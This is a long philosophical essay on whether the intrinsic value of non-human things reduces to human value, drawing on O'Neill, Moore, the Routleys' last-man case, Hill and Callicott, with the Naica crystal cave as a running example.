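# Whether the Intrinsic Value of Non-Human Things Is Only Human Value: A Problem for Moral Realism

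## What it means to say that a thing has value in itself

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, rather than because it is useful for something else. Philosophers have traditionally attributed it to things like happiness, knowledge and virtue. Since the early 1970s, environmental philosophers have argued that species, forests, canyons and whole ecosystems have it too. Critics answer that a canyon cannot value anything, that whatever value it has must come from people, and that claims about its intrinsic value are therefore really claims about human values. If the critics are right, many claims that seem to be about the world may really be about humans. That seems to be a problem for moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels about them.

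A cave in Mexico illustrates the dispute. In 2000, miners at Naica, in Chihuahua, opened a chamber 300 metres down that held some of the largest natural crystals ever found. Chemistry World's *Preserving the Naica Cave of Crystals* reported that people could enter only because the mining company's pumps kept the water out, and that their visits were changing the cave's chemistry. Juan Manuel García-Ruiz, who studied the crystals, told National Geographic that if the pumping stopped, the cave would flood and the crystals would start growing again. He wondered whether to keep the pumps running for the sake of future visitors. The pumps are now off, and *Naica Crystal Caves* reports that hot water has filled the mine and nobody can reach its caves. García-Ruiz expects that there are other caves at deeper levels with crystals of similar size.

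Suppose someone thinks a cave that no one will ever visit is worth preserving for its own sake. Conservationists already act on judgements close to this one. *Rolston, CNV, Chap VI*, Hettinger's teaching notes on a chapter by the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III, mentions the "angel hair" of Mammoth Cave, crystal threads so fine that protecting them means keeping people out.

The objection to the claim is that crystals care about nothing, so nothing matters to them. If the cave has value, someone must have given it that value, and people are the obvious candidates. *Environmental Ethics* defends a careful version of this objection, in which value is a relation and one party to it must be an evaluator who is at least sentient. On that view, someone who locates value in the object alone is only describing properties that could contribute to its value once there is an evaluator.

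Working scientists disagree about intrinsic value too. In 2024, a group of 33 ecologists issued the Conguillío Statement, which lists considering "the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems" among their professional responsibilities. In a 2026 reply, *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman argued that ecologists use the phrase in more than one sense, often without saying which. Sometimes they mean only that people value ecosystems for their own sake. At other times they seem to mean something that binds everyone, including people who do not care about ecosystems. The charge that intrinsic value is only human value affects these two claims very differently, so the senses have to be distinguished first.

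### Three senses of "intrinsic value"

The standard map of the ambiguity comes from O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, who found three senses in use:

- Non-instrumental value is value as an end, for the thing's own sake. Its opposite is instrumental value, the value of a means. The cave has non-instrumental value if it is worth preserving quite apart from tourism, research or ore.
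- Moorean intrinsic value, after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, is value that depends only on a thing's non-relational properties. The structure of the crystals could give the cave this kind of value. The fact that few other caves resemble it could not.
- Objective value is value that a thing has independently of what any valuer thinks or feels about it. A valuer is a being able to value things, that is, to care about or favour them.

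Non-instrumental value is the least mysterious of these, because instrumental value seems to require it. If everything were valuable only for the sake of something else, the chain of reasons would never end. Richard and Val Routley concluded in 1980, in a passage that Callicott (1995) quotes in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, that some things must be valuable other than as means. The argument does not show which things these are, and they might all be human experiences.

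To call something objectively valuable is to make a different sort of claim, a metaethical one about what value is and where it comes from. It leaves open which things have value. The idea that value exists "independently" of valuers is also ambiguous. O'Neill distinguishes a weak reading, on which the value exists even when no valuers do, from a strong one, on which we can say what the value consists in without mentioning valuers. A value could be independent in the weak sense but not in the strong one.

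Inconsistent terminology has added to the confusion. O'Neill records that J. Baird Callicott, an environmental philosopher, used "inherent value" for non-instrumental value and "intrinsic value" for objective value, while Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature*, used the two terms the other way round.

Non-instrumental value, which a thing has for its own sake, is easy to confuse with Moorean intrinsic value, which it has because of what it is in itself. *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?* (Schwenkenbecher and Rubin 2019) distinguishes them by comparing an authentic Van Gogh with a perfect replica by an anonymous art student. The two paintings share all their intrinsic properties, yet one can coherently think the original more valuable, and mean by this something other than its price or the crowds it draws. Two things cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other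 respect, a principle philosophers call supervenience, and the only relevant difference here is that Van Gogh painted one of them. That is a fact about the painting's relation to a person, so at least part of its non-instrumental value is not Moorean.

Many people seem to value the original both for its own sake and for its origin. The example depends only on this being possible, so it still holds if someone objects that the original's extra value is all instrumental, a matter of prestige or historical evidence.

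O'Neill discusses a parallel case about wilderness. John Muir opposed the damming of the Hetch Hetchy valley in California because he thought wild mountain parks should lack all "marks of man's work". The valley then has value because of a negative relation to humans, their absence, but it does not follow that it is valuable as a means to human satisfaction. O'Neill argues that only some of the values things have through their relations to other things depend on relations to humans, and only some of those consist in being useful to humans. Anyone who prizes the unvisited cave partly because no one has been there values it as Muir valued the valley.

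The same confusion turns up in arguments about rarity. Conservationists give rare species and habitats special weight, but rarity is a relation, since a flower is rare only because there are few others like it. Some philosophers have concluded that an ethic which credits nature with intrinsic value has no room for rarity. O'Neill argues that this equivocates, because an environmental ethic needs nature to have non-instrumental value, whereas rarity cannot supply Moorean intrinsic value. Newman lists rarity among the considerations that fail to establish intrinsic value, because "rare" describes how uncommon a thing is, not its worth. Both can be right, since rarity doesn't make a disease worth preserving but may add to the value of something that already is.

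*Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value* (McShane, 2007) points out that a thing can have value that comes neither from its usefulness nor from the thing itself. A memento, for example, is not a tool, but it matters because of the person or event it recalls. Its value is derivative, meaning that it depends on the value of something else, but the dependence is symbolic rather than causal. So showing that a forest has value beyond its usefulness does not show that it has value for its own sake. People might treasure it as an emblem of their nation, in which case they would ultimately care about the nation.

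McShane also offers a broader classification, which groups theories of intrinsic value by their accounts of what intrinsic value claims are about. Three of her four groups match O'Neill's senses fairly well.

| What the claim is about | What it comes to for the cave | Nearest of the three senses |
|---|---|---|
| The role a thing should play in moral decisions | People have duties to the cave, or its value outranks others | None |
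| The way it makes sense to care about a thing | The cave merits care for its own sake | Non-instrumental value |
| The properties that make a thing valuable | The cave owes its value to its own structure | Moorean intrinsic value |
| The metaphysical status of the value | The cave would keep its value if there were no valuers | Objective value |

McShane, whose own account concerns the way it makes sense to care, holds that no group logically entails another, though accepting one can make the others look attractive. The group about moral decisions deserves particular caution because much conservation rhetoric depends on it. Newman draws a comparison with art, where someone who destroys a painting may wrong the people who value it but does not wrong the painting, even if it was valuable for its own sake. Things that are valuable for their own sake also need not take priority in a conflict.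 McShane borrows an example from the philosopher Dale Jamieson in which a person hanging by a thread thousands of feet above a river rightly values the thread more than a stamp collection, although the thread is only a means and the stamps are not.

### Where value comes from and what has it

The source of value is whatever makes something valuable, such as a valuer's attitudes. The object of value is the thing that has the value, which some authors call its "locus". O'Neill's main complaint about the environmental literature is that writers move from one to the other without noticing. He quotes the historian Donald Worster, who divided people into those who think nature has value independently of humans and those who see it as a storehouse of resources. Worster's division leaves out someone who thinks all value comes from human attitudes but still cares about forests as more than timber.

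There are such people, or at least there is nothing incoherent about being one. O'Neill's example is the emotivist, who thinks that value judgements state no facts and serve to voice the speaker's attitudes and to change the hearer's. Charles Stevenson, who worked out the best-known version, held that to call something intrinsically good is to approve of it for its own sake and to urge others to do likewise. O'Neill writes such attitudes with a "hurrah" operator:

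H! (The existence of natural ecosystems)

Emotivism does not restrict what a speaker may favour. It could be the speaker's own pleasure, the welfare of humanity, or a flooded cave. Although the attitude always belongs to a human, it can be directed at something non-human.

A person can also believe in objective value without believing that non-human things have value in themselves. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who believed in objective value, held that only states of conscious beings are good in themselves, and named virtue, pleasure, the fitting distribution of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. Moore allowed a world without humans some value, but very little. Ross's position is not strictly limited to humans, since other animals are conscious too, but a version limited to human minds would still be a consistent belief in objective value. On that version, the cave has no value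 of its own.

A view is anthropocentric if it grants non-instrumental value only to humans or their states. A value is anthropogenic if human valuing produces it, whatever its object. The emotivist who values ecosystems for their own sake treats their value as anthropogenic but rejects anthropocentrism. The narrowed version of Ross's view is anthropocentric, but the values it recognises are not anthropogenic.

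An argument can fail because it misses this distinction. According to O'Neill, critics of environmental ethics, H. J. McCloskey in particular, argue that intrinsic value in nature would have to be objective, that belief in objective value is indefensible, and that nothing in non-human nature therefore has intrinsic value. Even if belief in objective value is indefensible, it does not follow that non-human nature lacks non-instrumental value, which is what an environmental ethic chiefly needs.

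### Moral realism and the views that reject it

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin define moral realism as the conjunction of three theses, which apply to claims about value as well as to claims about right and wrong:

1. Cognitivism: moral thoughts are beliefs, and moral sentences state propositions that can be true or false.
2. Success: some of these propositions are true.
3. Stance independence: what makes them true is not the beliefs, attitudes, agreements or conventions of any judges, actual or hypothetical.

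Whoever denies at least one of these is an anti-realist, and the main rivals to realism differ in which one they deny.

Error theorists accept cognitivism, the view that moral claims aim to state facts, but they think these claims are all false. If they are right, neither the cave nor human happiness is valuable for its own sake, so error theory does not help anyone who wants to keep human values and discard the rest.

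Constructivists accept cognitivism and success but deny stance independence. They hold that there are moral facts, which depend on what valuers accept or would accept under stated conditions. For one kind of constructivist, the claim about the cave is true if the speaker, after bringing her beliefs and values into a stable balance, would accept norms that require valuing the cave. Some philosophers dispute whether constructivism is a form of anti-realism. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin mean a thoroughgoing kind of constructivism, in which the conditions presuppose no moral claims.

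Expressivists, the heirs of the emotivists, deny cognitivism, at least in its strong form. They hold that a person who calls the cave valuable expresses approval of it, or commitment to norms that favour it, rather than describing a moral fact. It is less clear what they should make of the other two theses. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin argue that expressivists can accept both, properly understood. Their argument relies on a modest notion of fact, on which "it is a fact that the cave is valuable" means only that the cave is valuable, and expressivists can say that too. Expressivists and realists then disagree about what moral language is for and what explains moral judgement.

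Relativism holds that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, and that no standard is uniquely justified. Realists must reject it, while anti-realists may accept it but need not, since a constructivist can hold that the same norms apply to everyone.

Applying these definitions to the three senses of intrinsic value narrows the dispute. Expressivists and constructivists can both make sense of valuing a cave for its own sake, and of valuing it for its non-relational properties alone. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin concede that constructivists may be unable to account for objective value.

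### Four claims inside one charge

The complaint that the intrinsic value of non-human things is "only human value" can now mean at least four things.

(a) The judgement is implicitly about human benefit. Someone who says the unvisited cave is worth preserving means that people gain from its existence, even if all they gain is the satisfaction of knowing it is there.

(b) The value has its source in human attitudes. The cave is valuable only because people favour it, or would favour it.

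(c) The judgement comes from a human standpoint and uses human concepts. "Valuable", "worth preserving" and even "cave" are ideas that humans formed for human purposes.

(d) Human values are the only values we can know to be real. People know from their own lives that things matter to them, but they have no comparable evidence that anything matters in any other way.

Critics do not always say which of these claims they mean, and each claim seems more plausible than it should because of its association with the others. Hardly anyone would deny (c). Claim (a) is far more contentious, because it implies that people who say they care about a cave are mistaken about what they mean. But (a) does not follow from any of the other claims.

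Claim (a) does not follow from (b), as the emotivist shows. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin give a more everyday example of a student, Adam, who owns a collection of rare vinyl records. He may value the records because they get him noticed or for their own sake. His attitude is the source of their value either way, but only in the first case does he value them for what they do for him. Claim (b) is only about whose attitude is the source of the value. To get from there to (a), a critic would have to add that humans can ultimately value only human benefit, which is a substantial psychological thesis that (b) does not contain.

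Claim (c) is true of every judgement that people make. The finding that the Naica crystals grew in water at about 58 °C uses a human temperature scale, but it is about water. McShane makes a similar point against Bryan Norton, an environmental pragmatist who objects that intrinsic value would have to exist "prior to human conceptualization, prior to any worldview". She observes that water may well have existed before anyone had a concept of it. Value could differ from water in this respect, but an argument that it does would have to rely on something specific to value, since humans make the judgements about both.

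As for (d), people can make meaningful claims about things they cannot know. The statement that there is another crystal cave below the flooded levels at Naica is about a cave, even if no one can ever check it. (d) also fits badly with (a). If "the cave has value in itself" just meant that people benefit from it, anyone who could measure the benefit could confirm the claim, and the sceptic would have nothing left to doubt. So anyone who uses (d) to question the cave's value already takes the claim to be about something other than human benefit.

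The four claims also bear on realism very differently. Claim (b) is the direct threat, because if human attitudes make things valuable, then the truth of value claims depends on a stance, and stance independence is false. Appealing to ideal or merely possible valuers does not avoid this. Suppose the cave is valuable because a perfectly informed observer would approve of it. Its value would then persist with nobody around, which satisfies O'Neill's weak reading of objectivity, but it would still depend on a hypothetical judge, and Schwenkenbecher and Rubin's definition rules out dependence on hypothetical judges too.

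Even so, (b) conflicts with realism only if "source" means what makes value judgements true. A realist can accept that human attitudes *cause* people to make such judgements. The conflict also requires that (b) apply to all values, since a realist could allow that a keepsake owes its value to its owner's affection and maintain that other values have no such origin.

Claim (a) is compatible with realism. Even if every judgement about the value of nature were really about human benefit, those judgements could still be true independently of anyone's attitudes, as they would be on the narrowed version of Ross's view. But (a) does threaten the belief that the cave matters for its own sake. Claim (c) is also compatible with realism, unless someone adds that the standpoint from which people judge also determines what is true, which would make it a form of (b) or of relativism.

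Claim (d) is harder to place, because realism is about what is true and (d) is about what people can know. There could be stance-independent facts about the value of caves that nobody can discover. A realist would find it awkward to stop there, however, because the same doubt may extend to human values. If we cannot know that the cave has value because such value would be independent of our attitudes, the same reason counts against our knowing that human happiness has value independently of our attitudes. A critic who relies on (d) therefore needs a reason for confidence in human values that this argument does not undermine, and the realist needs to explain how anyone can know of any stance-independent value.

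## Value in a world with no one to value it

One way to test whether a cave's value is really human value is to imagine a world without humans. If "the cave is valuable" means that people benefit from it, the claim should be false in a world that never contains any people. Philosophers have used two kinds of case to test this. In the older kind, the reader compares whole worlds that nobody will ever see. In the other, the last human on Earth destroys things that nobody will be around to miss.

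### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that, apart from the qualities of human beings, nothing seems good on reflection unless it is related to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought, for example, that no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He took people who call beauty objective to mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from minds. He allowed that someone may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, but he considered this a fact about the maker's motives. In his view, the things were still worth making only because someone could contemplate them.

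Moore replied in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will ever enjoy or dislike either one. Moore thought it still would not be irrational to think it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that if we had the choice, we would have a duty to produce it.

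Sidgwick had made a universal claim, so Moore needed only one imaginable case in which unseen beauty is better than unseen ugliness to refute it. He could therefore grant that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it, and that in any real choice some effects on conscious beings ought to come before mere beauty.

The example applies Moore's general method of isolation. We judge whether something has intrinsic value by considering whether its existence would be good if it existed quite alone, and we compare two things by considering which would be better to have existing alone. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, notes that isolation keeps instrumental value out of the comparison, since nothing is left for the thing to be useful to. But isolation also removes any value that depends on a thing's relations. For example, an original Van Gogh would lose its advantage over a perfect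 replica if Van Gogh had never existed. The method therefore suits Moorean intrinsic value but is a poor test of non-instrumental value in general.

A thing can also pass the test yet have hardly any value. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, Moore judged the value of unseen beauty to be "so small as to be negligible" beside that of the consciousness of beauty. He could explain the gap because he thought some wholes, which he called organic unities, are worth more than the sum of their parts. On his view, a landscape and the feeling it arouses would each be worth little alone, but enjoying a landscape that really is beautiful is among the greatest goods. This explanation also helps Sidgwick's side, because a reader who feels sure that the beautiful world is better may be thinking of what its beauty would add to a whole that included an observer.

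Moore applied his method of isolation to another case, a person who believes he is spending eternity among admirable friends and beautiful scenery, none of which exists. He judged this universe greatly inferior to one where the friends and scenery were real, both because it would contain fewer good things and because the person's belief would be false. So someone could agree with Moore that it matters whether the scenery exists, and still hold that this matters only when somebody is looking at it.

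Moore later gave up the view that unseen beauty has value. Lamb traces the change to *Ethics* (1912), where Moore wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he held that no state of affairs can be good unless its existence entails that somebody is having an experience. This change concerned which things have value, not the source of value. He wavered separately about the source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he also conceded in 1942 that Stevenson's emotivism had as good a claim to be true as his own view, but soon withdrew the concession and said he could not imagine what had induced him to make it.

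W. D. Ross agreed with Moore's later view. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asked readers to imagine a universe without minds and predicted that they would find nothing in it to call good in itself. Sidgwick, Moore and Ross all believed in objective value, but they judged much the same case differently. Moore offered little to settle the disagreement, since his argument consisted mainly of describing an extreme case and hoping that some readers would agree.

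### Routley's last man

In his 1973 paper "Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?", the environmental philosopher Richard Routley, who later changed his name to Sylvan, described a last man who has survived the collapse of the world system and sets about eliminating every animal and plant he can. Routley judged that the man acts wrongly, even if he kills them painlessly.

Routley was attacking a principle that he placed at the core of Western ethics, that people may do what they wish as long as they do not harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man meets both conditions, even if "others" includes animals, because no other people are left to harm, the animals do not suffer, and he does not injure himself. So if he acts wrongly, the principle is false.

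Routley then varied the case, and he and Val Routley (later Val Plumwood) returned to the variants in a 1980 paper. Each variant removes a feature that a critic might say produced the verdict.

| Case | What happens | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Last man | The sole survivor painlessly kills every animal and plant he can | Harm to other people, and animal suffering |
| Last people | A numerous but infertile last generation exterminates wild animals and turns the forests into plantations, for familiar reasons | Spite and wantonness |
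| Great entrepreneur | The last man is an industrialist who makes goods from renewable materials and recycles them at once, to raise output | Wilful destruction of resources |
| Vanishing species | Whalers hunt the blue whale to extinction for oil and meat | The strangeness of cases about the end of humanity |
| Plants only | The last man's world contains no other animals | Concern for sentient creatures |

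The case of the last people is important because they may have respectable reasons for their destruction, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping busy so as not to brood on their extinction. Lamb points out that anyone who condemns them can weigh different kinds of value against each other and conclude that what they destroy matters more than the real but temporary benefits they get. Callicott, who discussed the case in 1979, described the last people as acting from bitterness, which removes the respectable reasons the variant was meant to add. The case of the whales is realistic because other people are still around, but some of them care about whales, so the case does not exclude human interests.

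### The argument from the last man

Routley's 1973 paper did not mention intrinsic value. Lamb reconstructs its argument as a simple refutation, in which the principle of liberty permits what the last man does, what he does is impermissible, and the principle is therefore false. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, treats the case as an argument for extending intrinsic value beyond humans, and that takes further steps. The whole argument might go like this:

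1. If only effects on humans matter morally, the last man does nothing wrong.
2. The last man does something wrong.
3. So it is not the case that only effects on humans matter morally.
4. The best explanation of why he does wrong is that the things he destroys are valuable for their own sake.
5. So some non-human things have non-instrumental value.

Robert Elliot's objection, which Lamb discusses, concerns premise 1. Preference utilitarians think it good to satisfy a desire even if the person who had it never finds out. If someone in 1978 wants stands of mountain ash to be growing in 2078, that desire gives the trees' survival some value, even if no one is alive then. So the last man might do wrong by frustrating the desires of the dead. Lamb replies that the verdict would then depend on what people happened to want. The last man wants everything dead, and if none of his predecessors cared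 about forests either, preference utilitarianism permits the destruction, even though the destruction seems no better.

A human-centred theory might appeal to merely possible people instead. Nicholas Rescher held that an unseen sunset has aesthetic value because someone who was there would enjoy it. The Routleys thought such views were a disguised belief in intrinsic value. Lamb disagrees, and he seems right to, because these views still locate a thing's value in what it could do for people. They would also let the last man freely destroy whatever no visitor would appreciate. Premise 1 is safe only if "effects on humans" excludes effects on people who never exist, which seems fair because a benefit that nobody receives counts for little.

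Premise 2 is the moral judgement itself. Don Mannison, who described himself as "for the time being, a human chauvinist", asked what anyone could say to a person who does not share it. He thought defenders of the argument must show that their response is the right one, and that a survey of responses could not do this. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge it wrong to harm objects that cannot think or feel, apart from the objects' usefulness, though they seem to give inanimate things very little protection. If Mannison is right, these findings are evidence of how widespread such judgements are but cannot establish whether they are correct.

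His demand may be too strong, because few basic value judgements could meet it. It is unclear, for example, what one could say to someone who did not think pain is bad. But hardly anyone denies that pain is bad, while some careful philosophers deny that anything is lost when a world without minds becomes uglier or emptier. Intuitions also vary with the object. Stanley Benn suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, people who care about art would have further cause for regret if great works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many share this reaction.

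A more specific worry about these judgements is that nobody can really imagine an unseen world, because picturing Moore's mountains means picturing how they would look to someone standing there. As a claim about what is conceivable, this would imply that nobody can think about the Earth before there was life on it, since anyone who pictures the early oceans pictures them from somewhere. But we can think about the early Earth, because we can stipulate that no one occupies the viewpoint from which we picture it.

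The worry is more convincing as an explanation of why people judge as they do. A reader who imagines the two worlds may feel pleasure at one and disgust at the other, and mistake these feelings for a judgement about worlds in which nobody feels anything. Moore encourages the mistake by filling the ugly world with whatever is "most disgusting to us". If we leave out appearances and describe the worlds only as two collections of matter that differ in their chemistry, it is much harder to say why one should be better. But destroying the last man's forest still seems worse than destroying a heap of gravel, even if we describe the forest only by how many species live in it and how they depend on one another. So the worry about imagined observers damages Moore's example, which relies on beauty, more than it damages Routley's.

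### Whether the fault lies in the man or in the loss

Premise 4 infers the value of what the last man destroys from the wrongness of his destroying it. But perhaps his act is wrong only because of what it reveals about him. Hill took this approach to environmental destruction generally in a 1983 essay, which he summarises in *Finding Value in Nature* (2006). He suggested asking "What sort of person would do that?" and gave the example of an ungrateful heir who spits on his grandmother's grave after the mourners have gone. The heir's attitude is bad even if he harms no one and violates no one's rights. Similarly, Hill argued, people who see only human rights and welfare as reasons not to destroy nature seem to lack the natural basis of proper humility, gratitude and aesthetic appreciation.

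This extends easily to the last man. We can call him arrogant or callous without deciding whether trees have value of their own. The case of the last people does not entirely rule out this response, because people with good reasons for what they do can still have bad attitudes. For example, they might have thought of the forests only as land to clear.

The usual reply is that the character flaw itself needs explaining. Nobody thinks worse of a person for being indifferent to gravel, so if indifference to a forest is a defect, the reason presumably has something to do with forests. Hill's own example seems to work this way, since spitting on the grandmother's grave is ugly only because she deserved gratitude.

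On the earlier account, Hill could answer that the connection is psychological, in that people who cannot care about nature for its own sake tend to lack humility in other ways. But then destroying the forest is only evidence of a flaw, and that evidence can be misleading. If the last man has been humble and grateful all his life and clears the forest anyway, anyone who still thinks he acts wrongly needs a further reason for thinking so.

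Hill's later paper largely accepts the point. He proposes a broader virtue, "appreciation of the good", a readiness to find and respond to value in all sorts of things. He acknowledges that this virtue bears on nature only if parts of nature are valuable for their own sakes, and that otherwise appreciating them would be optional. The virtue therefore presupposes the forest's value and cannot replace it in explaining what is wrong with the last man. Hill still rejects the idea that such value is an independently existing property. He thinks that calling something valuable in itself implies that it is worthy of being valued for its own sake, and that people who value it this way need not be mistaken. He suggests that the speaker is, in part, endorsing that attitude and perhaps expecting other informed and reasonable people to share it.

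Another approach leaves out the agent. Suppose an asteroid sterilises the Earth a year after the last human dies. Nobody's character is at fault, so if this is bad, it must be because of what is lost. Hill thinks many people would count it as a further misfortune if the Earth became a lifeless rock after humans had disappeared, though he attributes this largely to concern for animals.

In a 1983 paper that Lamb quotes, Janna Thompson imagined that aliens caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous by testing neutron bombs on Earth. Several million years later, new ecosystems had developed that were arguably as valuable as the old ones. If such destruction is wrong because it reduces the value of the world's environments, then perhaps the aliens did nothing wrong, and neither would last people who left enough alive for a recovery. Yet preservationists would hardly excuse human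 destruction because the Earth will recover in a million years. Thompson concluded that preservationists really want people to live more respectfully with nature, which does not follow from the claim that natural systems have intrinsically valuable properties.

Lamb answers that the aliens destroyed things of intrinsic value, and that a later recovery would not make this permissible. He is right that replacing something valuable does not always make up for destroying it. But the extinction was just as destructive if an asteroid caused it, and someone who condemns the aliens may not feel comparable regret in that case. Lamb also argues that naturalness contributes to value. This could explain the difference, since bombing interferes with natural processes and an asteroid impact is one. A simpler explanation is that people are partly judging the aliens. Hill thinks that most objectionable acts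 are wrong for more than one reason, and that seems likely here. If so, the last man's bad character does not refute premise 4, but how strongly people react to him is a poor measure of the value of what he destroys.

### When nothing alive is at stake

Routley's last man kills living things, so his case does not directly support the view that a crystal cave has value. The plants-only variant extends the argument beyond sentient creatures, although the Routleys recognised that utilitarians who care only about sentience will reject the verdict. A further extension would put the last man on a planet of rock and ice, where he spends his final day dynamiting crystals or breaking up a glacier.

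It is much less obvious that he does anything wrong. Lamb suspects that even the most ardent environmentalists would find it odd to attribute intrinsic value to the molten rock inside the Earth, although it is as natural as anything else. But Hill includes the Carlsbad caverns among the things most of us could say we value for their own sakes. The Routleys described an Aboriginal community that holds a place sacred and believes its obligation to the place outlasts the community. Members of that community would object to a uranium mine there even if none of them would be alive to see it. So people make such judgements about places as well as organisms, but in this example the judgement may rest mostly on the belief that the place is sacred.

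If crystals matter and magma does not, something must distinguish them. Beauty is the obvious candidate, but it revives the suspicion that we are only responding to how things look to us. On the Routleys' account, diversity, naturalness, integrity, stability and harmony all contribute to a thing's value and limit one another. An ice sheet is natural and may be stable, but it is not very diverse, so on this account destroying it might be a lesser wrong than destroying a forest. Hyde quotes Richard's later remark that value seems "much more patchily distributed across the universe" than it would be if all living things had equal worth.

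Another possible explanation for the weaker verdict is that the last man does wrong because he harms living things, even if painlessly, and rocks cannot be harmed. If so, his case never supported the value of rocks, and the faint unease about the crystals comes from somewhere else. The weaker verdict fits either explanation, so someone who thinks the cave at Naica is valuable for its own sake will need an argument that does not begin with the killing of animals and plants.

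### What the cases leave open

If someone judges that the forest the last man destroys is valuable for its own sake, their judgement is a counterexample to claim (a), that such judgements are implicitly about human benefit. They know that nobody would benefit from the forest's survival. Lamb suggests that, at a minimum, the cases show many people that they value parts of nature intrinsically. Ross could accept this conclusion about what people value and still maintain that they are mistaken about what is valuable.

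The cases do not refute claim (b), that the value has its source in human attitudes. The people who judge the last man are alive, and their present attitudes can be about a world without humans. As Lamb shows, the examples count only against a form of subjectivism on which the valuer must exist in the same world as the value. Mannison accepted something like this when he said that a world without valuers has no values, but subjectivists need not agree. Moore's worlds also pose a difficulty for realists who define value as what it is fitting to value, since they must explain how this definition applies where nobody could value anything.

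The Routleys denied Mannison's assumption that they were committed to objective value. In their 1980 paper they rejected both subjectivism and objectivism and called their own position "nonjective". On this view, value always depends on a valuer in some possible world, but the valuer need not actually exist. They did not want to rely on actual people because, as Richard Routley had written in 1973, whether the blue whale survives should not depend on what humans know or see on television.

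Some possible valuers, however, would be delighted by a devastated planet. The Routleys therefore added that the values concerned determine which valuer is relevant. Lamb takes this to mean that a thing's value comes before its possible valuer. But if the forest's value determines whose valuation counts, it is hard to see what the valuer contributes, and the position looks very close to the objectivism that the Routleys rejected.

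## Values that come from humans but are not about humans

Many philosophers have thought that nothing would have value if nobody valued anything. Early in the twentieth century, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband argued that value is a relation between an object and a mind that appreciates it, and that without will or feeling there would be no value. The American philosopher David Prall held that a thing's value consists in somebody's liking or disliking it. Ralph Barton Perry gave the idea its best-known form in 1926, when he wrote that any object acquires value when someone takes an interest in it.

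All three accepted a version of claim (b), that value comes from the attitudes of valuers. But Perry's formula does not limit what people may take an interest in, so a forest or a flooded cave could have value.

### Callicott's theory of conferred value

Callicott turned this idea into a theory of the value of nature. *Intrinsic Value in Nature* starts from the dictionary definition of "intrinsic" as belonging to a thing's essential nature or constitution. Helium's inertness and a billiard ball's mass are intrinsic in this sense. Callicott argues that, from the standpoint of modern philosophy, nothing has value intrinsically, not even a human being. His reason is the division between subjects and objects that modern philosophers inherited from Descartes. A person can be depressed about nothing in particular, but a desire is always for something, such as a car or another person's love, and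 valuing resembles desire in this respect. So "value", he writes, is "a verb first and a noun only derivatively", and nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything, just as nothing would be desirable if nobody desired anything.

In this theory, the difference between means and ends is a difference in how people value things. People value a shovel as a means to digging. They can also value things as ends, and nature has intrinsic value when someone values it for its own sake.

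Callicott's example is the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized fish that lives in a desert pool and that nobody could want for sport or meat. When farming businesses threatened it by pumping groundwater, the Californian fishery biologist Edwin Pister and his allies took its case to the US Supreme Court and won. The fish can live in water several times saltier than the sea, so its kidneys might one day interest medical researchers, but Callicott reports that Pister fought for the species because he cared about it whether or not it was useful. On Callicott's theory, a species gets its intrinsic value from that kind of caring.

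On this view, if someone values a traffic cone for its own sake, the cone apparently has intrinsic value too, which might seem to grant intrinsic value too easily. Callicott answers that people do not value things arbitrarily, because they give one another reasons. If a gardener is about to smash a cracked pitcher to improve her soil, a friend may point out that it would still hold dried flowers. People also give reasons for valuing things as ends, as abolitionists did when they argued that enslaved people mattered for their own sakes. Callicott thinks environmental philosophers should do the same for nature.

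But Callicott doesn't explain what makes a reason for valuing the pupfish a good one. The comparison with desire obscures this problem because "desirable" can mean either that people desire a thing or that it is worth desiring, and "valuable" is ambiguous in the same way. If a reason is good only when it persuades people, Callicott has just described persuasion. If it can be good even when it persuades nobody, then whether the fish is valuable depends on more than whether anyone happens to value it. Most later versions of the theory try to solve this problem by appealing to norms, or to what people would value if they were better informed.

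Callicott applies his theory to people as well. Kant held that rational beings have absolute worth. He called it a subjective principle that each of them regards his own existence as an end, but thought it became objective because every other rational being regards himself in the same way. Callicott cannot find the step that turns many acts of self-valuing into a value that nobody confers. He thinks we gain at most a "functional equivalent" of objective value when we realise that others value themselves as we do. If he is right, human worth also comes from acts of valuing, so a critic cannot use the theory to show that the pupfish has "only" conferred value while people have something better.

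### From the source of value to its object

Critics who think that conferred value must be human-centred seem to rely on an argument like this:

1. All value comes from human attitudes.
2. Human attitudes always aim, in the end, at human interests.
3. So only human interests have non-instrumental value.

The argument depends entirely on its second premise, which resembles a familiar mistake about selfishness. All my desires are mine, but it does not follow that I desire only my own benefit. A mother who wants her son to flourish has a desire of her own about somebody else. If an attitude had to be about whoever holds it, each person could value only herself, and not even other humans.

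The Routleys rejected the inference in their 1980 paper. O'Neill, who draws on them, points out that an emotivist has no reason to assume either egoism or its species-wide counterpart. In a 1981 essay quoted in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor accepted that humans must do the valuing, but insisted that "the value so ascribed is not human value", because it does not derive from considerations of human well-being or rights.

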